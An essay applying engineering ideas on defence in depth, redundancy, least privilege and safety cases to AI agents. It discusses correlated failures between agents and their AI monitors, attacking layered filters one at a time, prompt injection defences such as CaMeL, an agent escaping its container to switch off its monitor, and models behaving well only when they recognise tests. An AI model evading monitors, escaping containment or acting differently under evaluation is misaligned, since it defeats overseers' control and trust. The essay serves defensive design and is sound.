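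Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash, which clogged them. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat a reading of four failed engines as an instrument fault. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash cloud.

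A shared cause can come from the surroundings, as ash does, or from the design. The Ariane 5 rocket had a backup guidance computer identical to the main one. On the rocket's first flight, in 1996, the software produced a number too large for the system to handle, and both computers shut down within milliseconds of each other. People can also be the shared cause. The same staff serviced all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 and left the same oil seals off each one.

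### Opponents look for the shared cause

Both formulas assume that failures are accidental. In the second, β is the share of those failures that affect every layer. An attacker who knows of a weakness shared by all three layers will use it every time, so against that attacker β is effectively 1 and the three layers protect no better than one.

Even layers that fail independently give less protection if an attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose each of three layers lets through one in ten wordings of a harmful request. An attacker who must beat all three at once, and who learns nothing from a refusal, needs about 1,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can tell which layer stopped a request can beat the layers in turn, keeping what works and making about 10 attempts on each. This takes about 30 attempts in all, provided that the tricks still work in combination.

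A developer can make this harder by sending the same refusal whichever layer stopped the request, and by closing accounts that collect many refusals. With the second measure, the layers delay the attacker and warn the developer, which is how security engineers tend to use them. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* points out that defence in depth slows an attack, so that it does less damage before somebody notices.

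*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* argues that the barriers around a nuclear site are not truly independent layers, because each one only detects or delays an intruder and all of them depend on someone responding. If no guards come, a second fence only delays the intruder slightly longer. Similarly, if a company's monitoring system raises an alarm at 2 a.m., the alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to stop the agent until morning.

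### When another layer makes things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that extra safeguards could cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells one of his examples, the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

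Every backup adds parts that can fail, and most backups also need something to decide when to use them. If an airliner's engine stops, a separate system has to detect this, cut the fuel and adjust the rudder. Engineers can't keep adding backups for that system, because each one would need another system to manage it.

A worked example in Downer shows that more can be worse even when the backups are independent. Imagine an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With k engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

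(1 − 0.99ᵏ) + 0.09ᵏ

where the first term covers an explosion and the second covers all the engines stopping without one. Two engines give about 2.8% and four give about 3.9%. The extra engines almost eliminate the risk of running out of thrust, but they double the number of things that can explode. Boeing made a similar argument, with much smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards around its nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that this could backfire. One of the new guards might be working with the terrorists. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, a force of 10 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, and a force of 100 has a nearly 10% chance. Guards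 may also pay less attention when they expect others to be watching, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but think Perrow's conclusion is too pessimistic. They argue that he assumed redundancy was the only way to make a system safer, when engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify the design. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive methods.

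Engineers who keep several layers try to make them less likely to fail together. They separate the layers physically, so that one fire can't reach them all. They test each layer regularly, because a backup that broke months ago looks the same as one that works. They also build the layers differently, which they call diversity. For instance, an aircraft may measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite.

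Diversity helps less than the formula for independent layers predicts. Downer reports that in experiments, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would have been. Engineers with the same training and specification tend to produce similar designs and to share assumptions about which conditions are normal. If every team designs its engine to survive a four-pound bird, a 20-pound swan will be a problem for every engine.

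Perrow and Sagan show that a new layer of protection can introduce its own hazard, and the engineers' methods are largely ways of finding and limiting such hazards, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A designer considering a new layer should therefore analyse it as a new part of the system and be prepared to leave it out.

### The layers around an AI model

At the end of 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby complained in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that none of the corporate or national safety frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. Most relied on tests such as red teaming and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse.

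AI developers have since described more layers. Anthropic (2025), in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with filters that check requests and answers as they pass. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are a very large file, so with this limit a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the security team would have more time to notice. Nuclear sites use delay in the same way.

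The layers that a developer can put around a model fall into five broad kinds, and each can share something with the others.

| Layer | What it does | What it may share with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model refuse harmful requests | The base model and training data behind the filters |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | The base model; examples of attacks used in training |
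| Monitoring | Looks for harmful behaviour during or after use | The base model; logs that the agent can edit |
| Containment | Keeps an agent away from other systems | The network and passwords that the monitor uses |
| Access limits | Restrict who can use the model, and for what | The team that configures the other layers |

The base model is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Developers often make a filter or a monitor by giving a language model extra training or instructions, and it is cheapest to start from a model they already have. Suppose the company with the coding agent uses a second copy of the same model to check the agent's proposed changes. A customer's support ticket contains a sentence that the agent mistakes for an instruction. The monitor reads the same ticket to check the reason for the change, and makes the same mistake. Both copies then fail on the same unexpected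 input, as Ariane's two identical computers did.

Two different models may still have learned from much the same text, and so may have the same gaps. The network is another common cause. An agent that steals an administrator's password may be able to leave its container and switch off the monitor in one step. People can also be a common cause, as the mechanics who serviced all three engines of the L-1011 were. If one team writes the filter's rules, sets up the container and decides who gets access, a mistaken belief about what the model can do will weaken all three.

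Sagan's warnings also apply, although nobody seems to have measured how much. An engineer who knows a monitor will check each change may approve changes more quickly, while the people who run the monitor may assume the engineer has read them. Managers reassured by both checks may let the agent work on the live database. The monitor also needs to see what the agent sees, so attackers have a second program to target that reads customers' records.

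A human reviewer is the layer least like the others, but people are poorly suited to the job. Watching a reliable system for a rare failure is very tedious and gives the reviewer little practice in handling one.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The value of using one language model to check another depends on how often they are wrong at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options.

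Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated mistakes, even across different companies and architectures. A company that buys its monitor from a rival developer is probably getting less diversity than it thinks.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers used a measure of similarity that corrects for this. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model judging other models' answers favours models similar to itself. This is worrying for a company that monitors its agent with a closely related model.

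Both results are good evidence against assuming independence, but neither gives a value for β that a developer could put into the formula. The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the company needs to know how often its monitor misses an attack that has already fooled its agent. Both studies also tested models from 2025 or earlier, and most of their questions were not attacks.

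Tests of complete sets of safeguards come closer to what a developer needs. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a system with an input filter, a language model and an output filter. None of the existing attacks they tried succeeded on a set of requests for help with catastrophic harm. When they instead worked on the layers one at a time and combined the results, they succeeded on 71% of the requests. Because they tested a system of their own, the figure is weak evidence about any particular commercial product, but it shows that a layered system's score can depend heavily on whether testers attack the layers separately.

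In the IH-Challenge experiment, adding a monitor to the retrained model cut the attackers' success rate from 11.7% of tasks to 7.1%, so the second layer stopped roughly 39% of the attacks that had got past the first. If the developers had assumed that the monitor would stop 90% of those attacks, they would have predicted a success rate of about 1.2%.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can measure how often their layers of protection fail together. Airliner parts fail so rarely that nobody can observe enough double failures to count, but the layers around an AI model fail often enough. A developer could send the same 1,000 attacks to the agent and the monitor separately. If each missed 100 and their failures were independent, they would both miss about 10 of the same attacks. If they both missed 40, the pair would let through four times as many as expected, and the developer could read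 those 40 attacks to find out what the two layers had in common. The layers may share more failures on new attacks, so the developer would have to repeat the test.

The developer could also add a layer that isn't a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, simple programs that check a complicated program's behaviour while it runs. They suit cases where checking a result is easier than producing it. For example, the company's database could block the deletion of more than 1,000 accounts in one night unless a second engineer agrees. This rule has no training data and doesn't read support tickets, and it would have stopped the agent from deleting 30,400 accounts at 2 a.m.

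## Removing hazards by design and limiting what software may do

The database rule that blocks the deletion of more than 1,000 accounts limits what the agent can do, so it works whatever the agent's reason for deleting them. Military engineers rank limits of this kind above warnings and training, and in the 1970s computer scientists worked out principles for setting them. Since 2025, researchers have built AI agents on those principles and measured how many tasks the agents can still complete.

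### Five ways to deal with a hazard

Engineers on American military projects follow the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), a successor to the 1969 standard that came out of the missile programmes. For each hazard, they consider five kinds of measure, from most to least effective. The company with the coding agent could use the same list for the hazard that active customers' records are missing from its live database.

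| Measure | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design | The agent works on a copy and cannot change the live database |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | A deletion only hides records, and the database erases them 30 days later |
| Add safety features or devices | The database blocks deletions of more than 1,000 accounts |
| Add warning devices | An unusually large deletion sets off an alarm for the engineer on call |
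| Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Engineers learn to recheck their approvals before the night's jobs run |

Engineers may move down the list when a better measure isn't feasible within the project's limits on cost, schedule and performance. But no amount of training or warning can reduce a hazard's probability level to "Eliminated", and engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone if an accident could kill or permanently disable someone.

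Training here means training people. Developers who train a model to refuse dangerous commands are changing its design to make an accident less likely, which is the second measure in the table. This change is harder to check than the database's 30-day rule, because the company can read the rule but has to infer from tests what the retrained model will do.

### Grading software by its authority

The Department of Defense doesn't apply its usual risk calculation to software, because nobody can estimate from historical data how often a program written for a single application will fail. Engineers instead combine the severity of a potential accident with how much control the software has.

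An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could partially disable someone for life, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident makes someone miss at least a day of work, and a negligible one does less harm. The numbers in the table are the resulting grades, where 1 is the most demanding.

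| Authority of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls hardware, and nothing can catch a mistake in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Needs something else to complete its commands, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
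| 4. Gives information that operators can ignore without causing an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The grade sets how much analysis and testing the software needs. Grade 5 software needs no safety work, and grade 4 needs tests aimed at safety. Grade 3 needs in-depth tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Grade 2 adds an analysis of the design, and grade 1 adds an analysis of the code.

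Suppose an army base has two lorries that use AI. In one, the AI marks nearby people on a screen for a human driver, who also has mirrors and a radar alarm. The other has no driver, and the AI steers and brakes. Either lorry could kill a pedestrian, so the severity is catastrophic for both. If nothing else can stop the driverless lorry in time, its AI has the highest authority and gets grade 1. The mirrors and radar work independently of the AI that advises the driver, so that AI has authority level 3 and gets grade 2.

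An AI that only advises the driver doesn't always get the milder grade. If the driver is reversing without a view behind and must brake as soon as a person appears on the screen, the AI has authority level 2 and gets grade 1, the same as the driverless lorry's. A driver who has stopped checking the mirrors is in much the same position, although the paperwork may still show grade 2.

Grade 1 is a serious obstacle for AI. Nagy and Sivapragasam examined the problem for the US Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). Engineers can review ordinary code and measure how thoroughly their tests exercise each decision in it, but they can't analyse a trained model this way. Testing every possible input would take too long even for a small system. Full rigour would therefore probably be impossible for an AI function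 that could cause a catastrophe.

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving the AI less authority until it reaches level 3. In their invented example, two robots deliver hazardous packages, and an image-recognition model takes over the steering near the recipient. Delivering to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. Level 3 is hard to reach in such cases because the AI may be the only part of the system that examines the data, so no other part can check its output.

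Their recommendation removes the need to analyse the code, but grade 2 still requires an analysis of the design. Their open questions include what such an analysis could mean when even the developer only partly understands how the network works. They also ask whether a technique without AI would do the job.

A project can go ahead without the required analysis. The programme manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a high risk. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe this manager as "pressured to meet military requirement". The standard at least puts the decision on record, but it relies on someone being willing to refuse the risk.

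### How defence ministries now treat AI

MIL-STD-882E still appears to be the current edition. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a September 2023 amendment as the latest version, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in May 2026. DeLuca and Vega (2024) write in *MIL-STD-882E* that the amendment concerned harm to civilians. By then, a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and could recommend revising it, cancelling it or adopting a civilian one.

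The Department of Defense has been adding guidance on AI alongside the old standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe courses that teach safety engineers to grade machine-learning functions and to check for AI versions of the rigour tasks. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that when no human is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its methods include isolating critical code from the rest and certifying a system for one task at a time.

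British rules are more explicit about when to leave AI out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires people's confidence in a system to match how much they rely on it. Imprecise requirements and unpredictable behaviour can make that confidence impossible to justify, and teams must not adopt AI where this presents too much risk. For any AI component with a major risk, they should record why they chose it over existing technology. Leaving the component out would be the first measure on the American list, since it eliminates any hazards the AI would have introduced.

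Teams must also define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably and monitor whether it is still operating within them. They must show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside those conditions. This is feasible for a model that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs. It is much harder for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can predict the full range of its inputs.

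The British rules are also looser than they first appear. The UK Ministry of Defence describes them as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The rules recommend but do not require that teams record their reasons for choosing AI. The UK Defence Journal reports that each major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, but this doesn't show that anyone has rejected a system because of the policy.

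### Always and never

The American standard covers unintentional harm, so an engineer can follow it without considering sabotage. Designers of nuclear weapons had to plan for both accidents and sabotage. A weapon must always work when the legitimate authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these two requirements the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

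Early nuclear weapons came close to failing the "never" half. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

Sandia's later designs relied on two kinds of device. A "strong link" keeps electrical power away from the detonators unless it receives a specific pattern of signals, which a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. A "weak link" is a part the weapon can't explode without, and engineers choose it to fail early in a fire, so that the heat disables the weapon before it can damage the strong link. As long as the weak link fails first, the weapon is safe however the fire scrambles the wiring, so the designers didn't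 have to predict every way that could happen.

Other measures restrict what people can do. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. Many weapons also contain a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code kept elsewhere. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied soldiers had access to the weapons.

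These measures make "always" harder to achieve. Suppose an officer turns the key without a valid order with probability p, and fails to turn it after a valid order with probability q. If the launch needs both of two officers, who act independently, then

P(wrongful launch) = p²

P(failed launch) = 1 − (1 − q)² ≈ 2q

If each key-holder independently has a 1% chance of turning the key wrongly and a 1% chance of failing to turn it when ordered, requiring a second key reduces the chance of a wrongful launch from 1% to 0.01% but raises the chance of a failed launch from 1% to about 2%. The Air Force compensated by connecting each group of missiles to several launch centres, so that one crew's failure to act would not prevent a launch.

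A lock on a weapon works only if the people in charge are willing to use it, and those who care more that the weapon always fires when ordered may weaken the lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders had kept the Minuteman codes set to a row of zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this.

Most AI agents are easier to design safely than a nuclear weapon, because it matters less that they always act when they should. If the coding agent refuses to delete 400 test accounts tonight, an engineer can delete them tomorrow. The company can therefore accept many wrongful refusals to prevent one wrongful deletion. This would not be true of an AI that controls an aircraft in flight or warns nurses that a patient has stopped breathing, because doing nothing in those cases is dangerous.

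### Least privilege and safe defaults

Computer security developed similar rules separately. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT, sets out eight principles for designing systems that several people share. The most influential is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, and Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military's "need to know" rule.

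The company's agent breaks this principle if its password lets it change every table in the database. An agent that fixes billing errors needs to read invoices and propose corrections, but not to delete accounts. Without permission to delete accounts, it could not be made to do so by an outdated approval or a stranger's support ticket.

Separation of privilege means an action requires two keys held by different people. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command. Companies often call a similar arrangement separation of duties. It helps against a dishonest employee, but two AI agents built on the same model would be a poor choice to hold the two keys.

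Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The alternative is to permit everything except a list of forbidden actions. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for refusing by default because designers will make mistakes. If designers forget to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, but if they forget to forbid something dangerous, nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. A list of commands forbidden to an AI agent has the same weakness, because an agent that can write programs has many other ways to achieve the effect of a forbidden command.

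The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's authority may have changed since. Similarly, the overnight deletion happened because the system relied on an approval that was hours old.

### Patching a flaw or designing it out

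Programmers have known these principles for half a century and often ignored them. In *Security Mindset*, elspood describes an organisation whose web software had the same kind of flaw year after year. Each time the testers demonstrated an attack, the developers added a filter to block it without changing the design, and the testers found another way in.

SQL injection, a common flaw, illustrates the alternative. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A website might ask for a customer's surname and paste the answer into a command that looks up the account. Somebody who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the surname early and add another command. A developer might block quotation marks, but this would reject surnames such as O'Brien, and attackers can often write the same character in another form.

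The lasting remedy is to send the command and the surname to the database separately. The database sets the structure of the command before it processes the surname, and treats whatever the customer typed as a name. This eliminates the hazard in the military sense, because developers don't need to know what attackers might type. SQL injection still occurs, mainly because developers don't use the safe method everywhere.

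Google has measured the effect of removing a different class of flaw. Many serious attacks exploit programs that read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, which some programming languages allow and others prevent. Google began writing most new code for its Android operating system in languages that prevent it. The company's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that such flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the old code was not rewritten. Some of the fall may have other causes, but a change this large is hard to attribute to better filters.

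Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it doesn't have the same remedy. A language model receives its user's request and an untrusted web page as one stream of text, with no separate channel that it always treats as data. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the web page, but can't guarantee that it won't. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), and advised designers to limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds.

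### Agents restricted by construction

Several groups have designed agents on that basis, aiming to ensure that an instruction hidden in a web page can't cause a harmful action even if it misleads the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL that does this with two language models and an ordinary program.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. In CaMeL, one model reads only this request and writes a short program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. This model never reads the notes, so text hidden in them can't change the steps. Another model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything.

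An attacker who can edit the notes could still replace Bob's address with their own, and the program would send them the document. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it. The software that runs the program checks these labels before every action. For example, a policy might allow a confidential document to be sent only to people who already have access to it, which would block the email to the attacker.

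The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The restrictions therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text per task in the original tests, which makes it slower and more expensive.

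CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions that break a policy, so somebody has to write good policies, and the software that enforces them has to be correct. A web page can still make a summary false, and users who have to approve too many exceptions may start approving them without reading them. Even so, the guarantee is a different kind of evidence from a low attack rate. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated depended on a model resisting an attack or a detector catching it, whereas CaMeL is designed for the possibility that the attacker already controls the model reading the notes.

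Agents with simpler jobs can work under simpler restrictions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns for restricting agents. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results. A customer-service agent built this way could send a password-reset link but could not read a malicious reply. In another, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper works through ten example applications but doesn't measure how many tasks each pattern stops an agent from completing.

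A newer result suggests that this protection reduces performance more when the work is less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which normally look at the screen before every click. The protected agent must plan the whole job in advance, including what to do if a window looks different than expected. It kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could also alter what appeared on the screen to steer the agent down the wrong branch of its plan, so the planning needed further safeguards.

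### Whether the tasks are narrow enough

Limiting what software may do carries over to AI only if the tasks are narrow enough for someone to specify the access they need. A missile's designers know every legitimate command it can receive, and the company knows roughly what its billing agent has to do. But a person who asks a general assistant to organise a house move may want it to read emails, compare removal firms, pay a deposit and change the address on a dozen accounts, and neither the person nor the assistant can list all the steps at the start.

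Developers can reasonably argue that broad access is what makes such an assistant valuable. An agent that must ask before opening each file saves its user little time, and it can't pay the deposit without access to the user's bank account. This supports elspood's doubt that AI researchers would accept limits like those web developers accepted, because an agent's developers would have to give up part of their product.

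An agent can have broad access over its lifetime without having it all at once. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes generating a separate policy for each task from information the system already trusts, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. An assistant arranging a house move could have permission to pay one removal firm up to £300 on Tuesday, and lose that permission once the payment goes through. A company could likewise give its customer-service agent a password that opens one customer's record and expires when the support ticket closes.

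Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rough guide to which permissions an agent may combine. In any one session, an agent should do at most two of three things: read untrusted text, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate with the outside world. A task that needs all three requires human supervision. The rule is easy to apply but doesn't guarantee safety. An agent that reads malicious web pages and can post messages may do harm without seeing any private data.

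Restrictions can give an agent more freedom inside its boundary. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to certain files and network connections reduced the agent's requests for permission by 84% in the company's own use. With fewer requests to read, users were more likely to read them. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the boundary prevented.

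Granting access per task works less well when the agent has to read something untrusted to find out what the task is. For example, AgentDojo includes requests to do whatever a particular email asks. CaMeL can't complete these safely because it is designed to stop emails from supplying instructions. A person could read the email first and write their own request. If that takes too long, the company can give the job to an agent that has no access to the live database, so that it can't read or change the customers' records whatever the email says.

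## Showing that a system is safe enough before it runs

An agent with no access to the live database can still do other damage, so the company has to decide whether its precautions are good enough before it switches the agent on. In aviation and nuclear power, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to run the system. The manufacturer of a new airliner has to show the regulator that it is safe, and the required failure rates are so low that testing alone can't prove the airliner meets them.

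### What a clean test record proves

The American target for an airliner's critical parts, no more than one failure in a billion hours, makes sense when considered across a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 90 million flight hours. A failure with a rate of one per billion hours has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* quotes a version of the standard without numbers, under which the failure is not expected to occur in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

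Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The probability that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true failure rate were 3/n or higher, a clean record would therefore turn up at most 5% of the time. So after n trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that

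p < 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks |
| 1 in a million tasks | 3 million tasks |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one test rig |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tasks to demonstrate one in a million.

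AI developers have an advantage here because they can copy the system they are testing. Three million tasks of an hour each would take one agent about 340 years, but 1,000 copies could finish them in about four months. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million is therefore expensive but possible for many AI systems.

The bound holds only if the system stays the same and every failure is noticed. A developer who retrains the model has to start counting again. If the checker catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

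The trials must also represent real use, and they don't if a model behaves differently under test. Unlike an engine, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real work. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 300 of 3,000 clean trials then give any information about its behaviour in use, so the bound is one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials gives a bound.

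In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advised tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a sensible precaution, but developers can only count the cases in which a model shows some sign of having noticed.

### How aircraft engineers get beyond testing

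Nobody can test flight software for 340,000 years, so engineers rely on understanding the system and checking each stage of its development. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into eight steps, which the table illustrates with an autopilot.

| Step | For an autopilot |
|---|---|
| Describe the surroundings | How the aircraft flies, what the weather does, how often sensors fail |
| State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range |
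| Look for hazards | The nose pitches down without a command |
| Write safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | A new fire suppression system brings hazards of its own, so the engineers repeat the analysis |
| Specify how the system will work | Compare several sensors and ignore one that disagrees |
| Verify the finished system | Review the code and test it |
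| Assemble the argument | Explain why the aircraft may enter service |

Verification is slow and expensive, but the aviation industry knows how to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The engineers had not accounted for how likely a single sensor was to fail or what the failure could cause.

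This history is a warning for AI developers, who mostly test the model. Even perfect tests of the model would cover the part of the process that causes the fewest accidents in aviation. An agent could pass every coding test and still delete 30,000 customers' records because nobody had required it to recheck an old approval.

Verification is also much harder for AI than for an autopilot, because nobody understands how a trained model works in every circumstance. The developer of a general-purpose model can't complete the first five steps, because they depend on where customers use the model. Whoever builds the application has to complete them instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would most help application builders. The company with the database, for instance, would want to know how often the model follows instructions hidden in a support ticket.

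Aviation regulators avoid the problem by not certifying software separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only in its role aboard a particular aircraft. Engineers still expect good-quality software, just as they expect good-quality metal, but neither is enough to make an aircraft safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of the discussion of AI assurance is about general software quality of this kind.

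They make a partial exception for a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which aims to prove that a system meets a formal safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. By their count, the programme covers only three of the eight steps. It leaves out hazard analysis, the check on the requirements and the overall argument, which they consider the most important and the most likely to go wrong.

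Engineers who can't understand a whole system can sometimes restrict it to conditions they do understand. Protection systems in a nuclear plant keep pressure, temperature and coolant flow within limits without tracking in detail what happens in the core. The database's limit on deletions restricts the company's agent in the same way. Engineers can verify that limit with ordinary methods, even if they know very little about the model.

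### A safety case for the coding agent

A safety case puts the reasons for trusting a system in writing so that other people can challenge them. Its main claim depends on smaller claims, each backed by evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those are enough to support the main one. A defeater is a specific reason why part of the case might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining doubt would overturn its conclusion.

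Suppose the company gives its agent limited access to the live database again. The agent can now hide a record, and the database erases hidden records after 30 days. The main claim is that over the next three months the agent will not cause the permanent loss of an active customer's records.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can hide records but can't erase them | Permission settings; engineers tried to erase records with the agent's password and failed | The agent may find an administrator's password in a file |
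| Staff will notice a wrongly hidden customer within 30 days | In a drill, staff found all 50 accounts that a colleague had hidden | A customer who logs in once a year won't complain in time |
| Staff can restore a hidden record | They restored several last month | The format of the database has changed since then |

The argument is that the agent could cause a permanent loss in only two ways. It could erase a record itself, which its permissions prevent, or it could hide a record that nobody restores in time, which the staff's checks prevent. If there is a third way, the argument fails even though all the evidence is true. For example, the agent might mark an account as a duplicate, causing the billing team's program to erase it. A hazard analysis such as STPA is a good way to find such possibilities.

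The company then tries to answer the defeaters. It can search the agent's files for passwords, compare the hidden accounts every night with the list of recent payments, and repeat the restoration test. If it can't answer a defeater, it has to narrow the claim or let a manager decide openly whether to accept the risk.

This case does not depend on the agent behaving well. The company could have argued instead that the agent is reliable, citing 3,000 nightly runs on a copy of the database without a bad deletion. But by the rule of three, the chance of a bad deletion could still be as high as one in 1,000 each night, or about 9% over three months.

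### The safety case that missed a fire

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases drawn in a notation that represents the argument as a tree of goals and evidence. Widespread use is weak evidence that the method prevents accidents, because these industries also have inspectors, trained operators and long experience with their machines.

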